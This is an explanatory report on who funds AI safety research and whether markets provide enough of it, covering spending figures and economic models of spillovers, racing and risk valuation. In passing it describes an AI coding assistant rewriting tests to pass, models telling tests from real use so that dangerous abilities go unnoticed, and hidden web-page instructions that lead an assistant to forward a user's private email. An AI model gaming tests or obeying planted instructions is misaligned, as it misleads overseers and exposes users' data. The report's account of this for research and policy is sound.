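# Government funding of AI safety research and the market for AI safety

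## What is AI safety research, and who pays for it?

AI safety research is work to find, measure, prevent or limit harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program, interpret images and do many other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harms into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons), malfunctions (unreliable answers, or a system that escapes human control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Over 100 experts helped produce the report, which reviews the evidence.

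AI safety research is about twenty years old. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of 323 dated events through June 2026, starts with the opening of a philosophical institute at Oxford in 2005 and shows almost no funding before 2014. AI companies, philanthropists and governments now all fund the work, but it is hard to determine how much they spend.

### Four kinds of work

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2025, several companies tested whether their new models could help a novice develop a biological weapon. They could not rule it out, and they released the models with extra safeguards. Such tests have since become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. Evaluation research therefore includes work on the tests themselves.

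Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a developer might train a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, and the assistant might learn to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. An alignment researcher looks for a training method that doesn't teach this shortcut.

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. A language model consists of billions of numbers that the training process sets automatically, so its developers cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model flatters a user, suppress that pattern, and check whether the flattery stops.

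Robustness to attack is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. For example, an attacker might hide instructions on a web page for an AI assistant to forward its user's private email. Robustness researchers build attacks like this and then look for training methods or filters that stop them.

Safety research is hard to separate from ordinary product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique grew out of safety research and is now a standard part of how companies make chatbots useful. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the increase to the technique having stopped being a safety topic. Anyone adding up safety spending has to decide whether to include work on this technique.

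Operating costs raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI says that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This expense may well prevent harm, but it pays for running a safeguard, not for research. The figure is therefore different in kind from the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised in 2023 to give over four years to an alignment team, which was for research. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024.

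### What each payer can do

Companies have the models and the computing power. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can inspect a model's internal numbers, retrain it with one part of the training changed, and study it months before its public release. An outside researcher with a paid subscription mostly sees only the model's answers. Public computing schemes narrow the gap only a little. In *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) supports expanding the US government's pilot scheme for lending computing power to researchers, but acknowledges that the pilot offers a fraction of what the leading companies have.

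Philanthropies can move quickly. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant that staff approved 12 days after the first conversation. The grant was for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs active approval from one person besides the main investigator. Donors can also back work that has no customer. For example, Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

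This arrangement is vulnerable because it depends on very few people. In 2022, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety within half a year. When FTX collapsed that November, the money stopped, and some recipients had to return what they had received.

A legislature can require a developer to test a model or disclose an accident, while a donor can only ask. Governments also hold classified knowledge. To judge whether a model gives real help towards building a weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and some of that information is secret. CNAS names classified access as one of three things that federal research can bring to evaluations, alongside neutrality and continuity. Neutrality matters because a developer that grades its own model has a stake in the grade. Continuity is more debatable. Public agencies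 may outlast any one donor's interest, but their priorities shift with politics, and in 2025 both the British and the American AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names.

No single funder has everything AI safety research needs, and some proposals would combine resources from several. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests a consortium in which government pays for staff and sets the direction, companies lend models, computing credits and engineers, and universities supply researchers and facilities.

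### What each payer spends

Philanthropic giving is the best-documented source of funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven funders with their giving in 2025 and their expected giving in 2026. The totals below are sums of its rows.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
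| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 30 | about 50 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |

Many of these numbers are rough guesses, as the bulletin's footnotes make clear. For example, the bulletin calculates Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. It estimates $250 million for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation, based on the foundation's announcement of $130 million in grants and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The bulletin also counts some money twice because one funder gives to another.

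Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations), and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its 2025 figure is about $50 million lower than the bulletin's. The bulletin counts all public grants from two funds, so its figure probably includes other kinds of work. With the lower figure, the 2025 total is about $500 million.

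Both totals overstate a year's spending on research itself, because they include training programmes and related work, as well as commitments that can last several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three years. But the totals also miss some spending, because the bulletin covers only the funders on its list and does not include Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants.

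Companies mostly do not publish what they spend on safety. The most useful exception is Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which in September 2026 began reporting how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The figure is self-reported and covers only one week at one company.

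Converting the percentage into dollars takes some guesswork. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $540 million, but this overstates spending on safety computing because the bill also covers running Claude for customers, and the 6% applies only to research. If research made up half the bill, an assumption used only for illustration, safety computing would cost roughly $270 million in six months, before salaries. A single developer's safety research could therefore plausibly cost as much in a year as all the listed philanthropists gave in 2025, but it could also cost much less, and the published numbers are not enough to tell.

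Grant records don't include this in-house work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, although its count of papers on the subject rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. This is probably partly because companies employ many of the researchers directly, and their salaries aren't recorded as grants.

In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone doing safety work at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field as a whole has about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in non-technical roles such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's commentary on the company's share prospectus.

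The field count is unreliable for companies. A reader objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its author replied in the comments that the safety share of staff at the non-technical organisations was a guess. In any case, a small team can have a large computing budget, so Olson's estimate does not contradict the sums above.

Company money and philanthropy are also becoming harder to tell apart. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, if stockholders approve, and has committed $200 million to studying the economic effects of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Anthropic has said little about what the fund will support. A funding table would list any safety grants from the fund as philanthropy,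 though their size will depend on Anthropic's share price.

For governments, the nearest thing to a total is again *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which adds up individual awards from public records:

- $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023
- $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research
- $36.5 million from Canada
- $20 million from the US National Science Foundation
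- $19.7 million from Australia

Together these come to about $309 million, spread over several years. If all of it fell between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, the average would be just under $90 million a year. These figures are minimums, because a table of public records can't include classified work and may omit an agency's own staff and computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that state-backed institutes for AI safety or security have spread to more countries.

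On present evidence, philanthropic funding is well ahead of visible government spending and may be several times as large. The same database supports the claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but that is probably wrong, judging by donors' own accounts. The database records about $335 million in itemised grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, and Coefficient Giving reports committing more than that in 2025 alone. The method leaves out donors' overall totals to avoid counting a dollar twice, so it misses much of what philanthropists give and makes governments' share look larger.

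All of these sums are small beside the cost of building AI. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' planned capital spending for the year. The $1.8 billion that philanthropists may give to AI safety in 2026 is about a quarter of one percent of that. The comparison is loose because capital spending buys data centres and chips that last for years and also serve ordinary cloud customers, while safety money goes largely on salaries and rented computing. The four companies also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the $1.8 billion leaves out the safety research that companies do themselves, which is perhaps the largest part of the total. The ratio gives a sense of scale but doesn't show how much safety research would be enough.

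### Who gains from the results

Three ideas from economics help explain why it matters who pays. The first is the public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and which is hard to keep non-payers from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, including people who paid nothing towards it. A published method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon is also a public good, since any developer in the world can use it.

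An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When someone hires a band for a garden party, the host and the band both benefit, but the neighbours lose sleep. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients bear much of the harm, though they neither bought nor sold the model.

A spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to anyone other than the organisation that paid for the research. For example, if an AI developer pays for a better defence against hidden instructions and publishes it, its rivals can use that defence for free.

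Safety research has these features to very different degrees. A filter that a supplier tunes for one bank's chatbot is an ordinary product that the bank will pay for. A company can also keep a finding secret, which protects its advantage and leaves everyone else's systems as exposed as before.

This leaves two questions. One is whether government should pay for AI safety research when companies and philanthropists already do, and if so, how much of it and which parts. The other is whether safety can pay for itself. Investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, and they expect to earn it back from customers.

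## Would companies fund enough safety research on their own?

A company will pay for safety research when it expects to gain more than the research costs. Companies therefore have reason to fund much useful work, because customers avoid products that fail. They lack this incentive for research that mostly benefits other people, and there are several reasons to think that much AI safety research is of this kind. Both sides rely heavily on theory because companies publish little about what they spend on safety research.

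### Results that rivals can copy

Economists described the spillover problem long before AI companies existed. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a company doing basic research can't foresee what it will find, and that many discoveries turn out to be useful mainly to someone else. A profit-seeking company will therefore do less basic research than would be best for society. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge a discovery without seeing it, and once they've seen it they no longer need to pay.

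A safety project can go unfunded even when it is worth more to companies than it costs. Suppose six companies develop AI models, and £10m of research would produce a method for detecting when a model hides its abilities during a test. The method would be worth £4m to the company that pays for the research and £3m to each of its five rivals, who could copy it. Its total value would be £4m + (5 × £3m) = £19m, nearly twice its cost. But a company that paid for it alone would lose £6m, so none would do so.

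Keeping the method secret wouldn't make the project worthwhile, because the method would still be worth only £4m to its owner, but licensing it might. If each rival paid £1.5m to use the method, the developer and every rival would each end up £1.5m better off. But Arrow's problem applies here, because the rivals would want to see the method before paying for it. Safety methods also tend to leak. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that patents and similar protections only temporarily limit the spread of new techniques, in a field where researchers have long posted their papers and code openly.

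Spillovers block a project only when it costs more than any one company would gain from it but less than everyone would gain together. If the method were worth £11m to the company paying for it, that company would go ahead even though its rivals would also benefit.

### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

Now suppose the method would also prevent £20m of fraud against people who have never used any of the six companies' products. Its total value rises to £39m, but the companies' decision stays the same, because they would receive none of the extra £20m.

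Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to create sexual images of a real person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the price of the system doesn't reflect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the same point about cars, whose safety failures can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer.

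Courts could correct this if every victim could sue and recover the full cost of the harm, because the company would then count that harm when it set its research budget. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and can't tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. Responsibility may also be split between the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the person who used it. A court also can't collect more than a company owns, so a company that could cause £500bn of damage but is worth £50bn has no financial reason to care about the other £450bn.

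The delay between safety research and its benefits weakens the incentive further. A company pays for research this year, while the accident it prevents might have happened in ten years or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) cites economic theory that companies systematically spend too little on prevention when the consequences arrive late. A young company may not expect to exist by then. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure just to survive, despite their high valuations.

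If hospitals and banks came to depend on a very large company's models, its managers might expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, and so take more risks. Bengio and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 but described the evidence for it from other industries as mixed.

### The cost of being late

Safety research takes time as well as money, and AI companies compete on speed. Bengio and colleagues explain that the race is so intense because training a leading model is expensive (an estimated $40 million for GPT-4, released in 2023), but answering one more question costs only a few cents. The company with the best model can therefore serve a huge number of customers cheaply, while the company in second place may struggle to recover its costs. This gives a company a strong reason to skip some tests if doing so would put it in the lead. Early airlines faced similar economics,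 with expensive aircraft and thin profits, and some skimped on safety.

One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a mathematical model of a race between three AI companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Moving faster gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

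In Gan's main scenario, the three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a rule held them all to the pace that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

These numbers aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition to produce that result. Competition looks powerful partly because this method attributes to it all the speed that other motives can't explain. Competition also accounts for a smaller share of the extra risk when the danger is smaller. Its share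 averages 65% in the main scenario and 44% when Gan lowers the initial chance of catastrophe to 25%, though it varies with the order in which he removes the causes.

The companies in Gan's model put 5% of their computing power into safety research. Making all of them raise this to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller improvement than slowing down achieves. The improvement is smaller because Gan assumes that half of what the companies learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Four times as much computing power therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, while slowing down gives the companies more months to learn. If Gan is roughly right, extra money for safety research can't make up for lost time, whether it comes from companies or governments, though it can make up for more if research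 responds better to money than he assumes.

In Gan's model, a company can't solve the problem by slowing down on its own, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. He also doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will slow AI development. Six AI and chip companies signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

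### Why companies pay for safety anyway

One argument for leaving safety research to companies is that customers will drop unsafe products. A bank won't keep a chatbot that reveals account details, and a software firm won't keep a coding assistant that deletes its files. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, scholars of law and economics generally accept that market forces give companies a reason to make products safe. Product liability law gives them another. Bengio and colleagues, who worry about underinvestment, acknowledge that a risky release could damage users' trust and a company's reputation, and that in the long run this damage could matter more to the company than the pressure to be first.

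Much safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also improves the product. A coding assistant that rewrites its tests is both misaligned and a bad product, and its developer loses money until someone fixes it. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability and alignment among the areas where safety work and capability work are hard to separate. They treat this as a problem for governments that want to share safety research without spreading dangerous capabilities. But the overlap helps with funding, because companies will pay for this work without public money.

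The spillover problem may also be smaller in an industry with a few large companies, because a large developer can capture more of the benefit of its own research than a small one can. If the company considering the research in the example above bought three of its rivals, the method would be worth £4m + (3 × £3m) = £13m to it, and it would pay the £10m.

Public evidence supports some of this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that developers invest heavily in alignment research, safeguards and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Company researchers also publish much of what they learn, including many of the interpretability papers released since 2020. Publishing helps a company recruit scientists and persuade regulators that it is responsible, and it costs little once the research is done. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated their plans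 for managing serious risks from their most advanced models, according to Bengio and colleagues.

All this gives companies a reason to fix problems that customers can see, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. But customers can't tell whether the chatbot would help a stranger make a weapon, and they would get no better service if the developer fixed that. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* accepts that companies have a reason to spend too little on safety when buyers can't find out how likely a failure is or how much it would cost. It also cites research suggesting that safety failures don't always damage a company's reputation in a simple way.

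When thousands of AI agents from different companies trade or negotiate with each other, they might fail together in ways that no company would find by testing its own agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time. This is a rough guess in a paper that argues insurers should take on this work, so it warrants some caution. But it fits the theory's prediction that companies study the failures of their own products closely and give much less attention to failures their customers wouldn't blame on them.

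The published risk plans have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them. They also cite a study that found companies kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments but not others.

### Sharing the bill

Companies could also solve the spillover problem by pooling their money. If all six companies in the example split the £10m equally, each would pay about £1.7m and get at least £3m in return. But each would gain even more if the other five paid.

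At least four companies have to join for the project to make money for its backers, because three would only break even. Four would get £13m for their £10m. A pool of exactly four might last, since any member that left would end the project and lose its own gain. Recruiting four is harder, because every company would like to be one of the two that stay out and get £3m without paying. Real companies would also disagree about what the method was worth and who should run the project.

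The industry has tried this on a small scale. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that summer, announced an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. The fund started with more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. The philanthropic funders listed earlier gave roughly fifty times that starting amount in 2025 alone.

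The fund shows that rivals can pay for research together. Its small size could mean that each company hoped the others would contribute more, or that companies prefer in-house research, where their staff can work with unreleased models and choose projects that suit the business. Either way, pooled money has so far done little to make up for the underfunding that spillovers would cause.

### When competition makes products safer

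Gan's companies compete by being early. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market where companies compete by selling more at a lower cost. Competition has a very different effect there. One company, the provider, trains a general-purpose language model, and several downstream firms pay to use it in their own products. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use the model to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so safety failures cost the agency money.

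The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safe.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

c = a + b / n^β

- **c** is the cost per unit, including the cost of safety failures.
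- **a** is what the cost would be if the model had perfect training.
- **b** is the extra cost per unit before anyone does additional safety training.
- **n** is the effective amount of safety training data, counting both the provider's and the firm's. The provider's data count for less because they are less relevant to the firm's particular task.
- **β** (beta) is how quickly failures fall as the amount of data grows.

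If, for illustration, a is 60p, b is 4p and β is 0.5, the cost per sale is 64p with one unit of data, 60.4p with 100 units and 60.04p with 10,000. The first 99 extra units save 3.6p per sale, while the next 9,900 save only 0.36p. A firm keeps adding data until the next unit costs more than it saves.

Tsoy finds that downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer failures has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The firm gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not, because they have only moved between firms.

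The effect can be large. If there are five firms, their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and β is again 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm's product has about 76% more effective safety data than would be best for the industry's profits. But if the calculation also includes the benefit to customers of cheaper products, the same five firms invest about 5% too little. Eight or more firms would invest too much by this measure as well.

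The provider is more likely to invest too little, because the spillover problem also arises within a supply chain. A safer model saves money for every firm that uses it, but the provider gets only the share of those savings that it can negotiate in fees. In one case that Tsoy analyses, a provider that gets half of the savings, and whose data carry over only moderately well to the firms' tasks, collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but they don't because each negotiates its fee separately.

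This shortfall makes the final product less safe only if the firms do no safety training of their own. If they do, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, but effort is wasted because five firms each pay for work that the provider could have done once.

Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum safety standard for the firms' products raises investment if it requires more than the firms already do. It also cuts their profits, and a very strict standard could make them stop using AI. A minimum standard for the provider's model could likewise drive the provider out of the market. A mild one may achieve little, because firms respond to a safer model by doing less safety training themselves. A subsidy raises both investment and profits, but taxpayers pay for it, though the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

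If a regulator shifts some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and everyone invests the same amount as before.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. It assumes that accidents grow in proportion to use of the AI and that the firm that causes an accident bears a cost for it. Neither assumption would hold for an AI that helped someone start a pandemic. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that AI doesn't disrupt their industry, and he hasn't tested the model on real spending. The model is a good argument for letting businesses such as travel agencies and their suppliers deal with everyday chatbot errors, but it gives no reason to leave research on severe risks to the market.

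Tsoy and Gan reach such different conclusions because safety training reduces costs and helps win customers for Tsoy's travel agencies, while caution delays Gan's developers and may lose them the prize. A real AI company faces both pressures, so competition could push it both to fix its chatbot's bad advice and to rush its next model.

### How good is the evidence?

Nobody has shown directly that AI companies spend too little on safety research. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought that economic theory and studies of other industries gave cause for concern, but they acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and that evidence on underinvestment was scarce.

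The 2026 edition doesn't repeat that admission, but it doesn't fill the gap either. Bengio and colleagues write that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to invest in reducing harm. Their reasons are again that harm can fall on third parties, that it can be hard to trace, and that companies are under pressure to release models quickly. They add that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but evidence on whether these work in the long term is limited so far.

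Better spending figures would help, but they wouldn't show whether companies fund enough safety research. Anthropic's 6% of research computing power could be far too low or quite enough, depending on how much harm the next pound spent on research would prevent. It would be more practical to compare different kinds of research. If companies spent heavily on problems that annoy their customers and very little on equally serious problems that hurt outsiders, that would be good evidence of a market failure. The estimate that fifty people work on interactions between AI agents is some evidence of this, but it's only one rough number.

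The theory is convincing enough to justify some public funding, but only for research that companies have little to gain from. They gain much less from tests for dangerous abilities than from work on a chatbot's reliability.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

Scientists and diplomats often call AI safety a global public good, meaning one that benefits people in every country. Blomquist and colleagues, a group from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, examine whether this is accurate. The two tests for a public good give different answers for different parts of AI safety:

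| Part of AI safety | Can an owner keep others out? | Does use leave less for others? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and researchers' time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| A secret testing method | Yes | No | Club good |
| A published testing method | No | No | Public good |
| A low risk of global catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

Blomquist and colleagues find that the definition of a public good best fits the knowledge that safety research produces, along with shared testing methods and plans for responding to accidents. The computing power, money and skilled people used in the research don't fit the definition, because two projects can't use the same chip or researcher at once.

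They also argue that the benefits of a safety measure naturally spread beyond the place that developed it. This is true of a measure that prevents a worldwide disaster, but less true of a filter on one company's chatbot, since a criminal can switch to another company's model. The knowledge of how to build the filter is a public good, but other companies still have to apply it.

Some safety knowledge is also risky to share. A better understanding of how a model works might help its developers control it, but it might also help a rival country build a more powerful one. Governments may therefore keep such research secret even when publishing it would make AI safer for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues think that tools for detecting harmful content, methods for testing safety and plans for handling accidents are easier to separate from capability research, and so better suited to sharing.

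Even where AI safety is a public good, governments won't necessarily pay for it. Government funding solves the problem among companies within a country, but the same problem can arise between countries. A country that funds safety research pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the world, so it has the same reason to hold back as the six companies in the example. It may also fear that a rival country will spend its own money on military AI instead.

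How serious this is depends on the kind of work. Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns:

- **A single breakthrough:** One country's success helps everyone, as with a new way of proving that a system will behave correctly.
- **Combined effort:** Progress depends on many countries contributing, as with common standards for assessing safety.
- **The weakest link:** The least careful country determines how safe everyone is, as with a disease that spreads from wherever surveillance is poorest.

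Free-riding does the least damage when safety depends on a single breakthrough, because one willing country is enough to fund it. It is a bigger problem when progress depends on combined efforts. When safety depends on the least careful developer, research funding alone can't solve the problem, because that developer can ignore a good method even if it is free.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn that the label could backfire. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that build the most powerful AI may feel less responsible for it. Companies might also do less research if they expected to have to give the results away.

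Countries don't have to wait for a global agreement. Nuclear safety developed mainly through national rules, and the improvements that the United States made after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 later contributed to international standards. A large country may also gain enough from research to pay for it alone. If a £10m project would prevent £12m of harm to a country's own residents, the country gains £2m by funding it, even if the rest of the world gets the results for free.

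## How much spending on safety can be justified?

Even if companies spend too little on safety research, it isn't obvious how much more anyone should spend. Governments face a similar question when they consider a new road barrier or air pollution limit, and they often answer it by putting a money value on a lower chance of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, is now on leave at Anthropic but wrote the paper before that move, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*.

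### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of saving a particular person. If 100,000 people each pay $100 for a car part that lowers their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they pay $10 million in total and can expect to save one life.

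Jones applies the same value to a much larger risk. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger is up to two decades away, people can spread the cost over twenty annual payments of $5,000, each more than 5% of GDP per person.

That 5% is an upper limit, because it is what people would pay to remove the risk completely. They would pay half as much to remove only half of it.

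Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. At the same rate, a 1% risk of death from AI would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

Jones acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was fairly short, and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. People could also see the virus killing others, while the 1% for AI is a judgement about something that has never happened. The comparison shows that a country will accept a large economic loss when it believes many lives are at stake, but not that spending on AI safety would save lives.

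### Jones's model

To deal with effectiveness, Jones builds a model in which one typical person decides how much to give up now for a better chance of surviving later. The danger comes once, at the end of a period that lasts about ten years. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

- **y** is income during the period.
- **x** is spending to reduce the risk, and **c** is what remains for ordinary consumption.
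- **u(c)** is the wellbeing that consumption brings.
- **δ(x)** (delta) is the chance of extinction, which falls as x rises.
- **V** is the value of the life that the person would have after the danger has passed.
- **β** (beta) reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future.

The first part of the formula is life during the dangerous period, and the second part is life afterwards multiplied by the chance of reaching it. The best level of spending satisfies this condition:

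u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing that a person loses by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much that dollar lowers the chance of extinction when spent on safety, and β × V is the value of survival. A person should keep spending until the two sides are equal. If the left side is larger even for the first dollar, the best amount to spend is zero.

Jones then needs a formula for how spending reduces the risk:

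δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ (phi) is the share of it that spending could remove. Jones sets α (alpha) using ξ (xi), the fraction of that removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and ξ is 50%. One year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second would cut it to 0.625%.

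| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The value of 180 comes from dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 a year. Jones lowers it when he solves the model, because people will be older by the time the danger arrives. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

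With these values, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. When he changes one parameter at a time, the answer stays above 5% in every case he reports. He also runs 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. From these results he draws his main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios even if future generations count for nothing.

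### A problem with the ten years

The baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, conflicts with another number in the paper. This spending adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is two-thirds of the reduction that money can achieve. Jones values the full reduction at only 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the people in the model would be paying 1.6 years' GDP for something worth about 0.4.

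The cause seems to be inconsistent units. The model counts time in ten-year periods, so a life worth 180 years of consumption should enter the calculation as 18 periods' worth, but Jones enters it as 180. This overstates the benefit of spending relative to its cost by a factor of about ten.

With the units corrected, the baseline calculation justifies no spending on safety, because even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth. If the risk is ten times higher, large spending is justified again. The table below shows the justified spending for different risks and values of ξ, with Jones's other baseline values unchanged. Five of the figures are his own, and the others follow from his formula.

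| Risk, by Jones's method | Risk, with units corrected | ξ = 10% | ξ = 20% | ξ = 50% | ξ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 8.3% of GDP | 8.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0 | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 8.0% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 16.3% |

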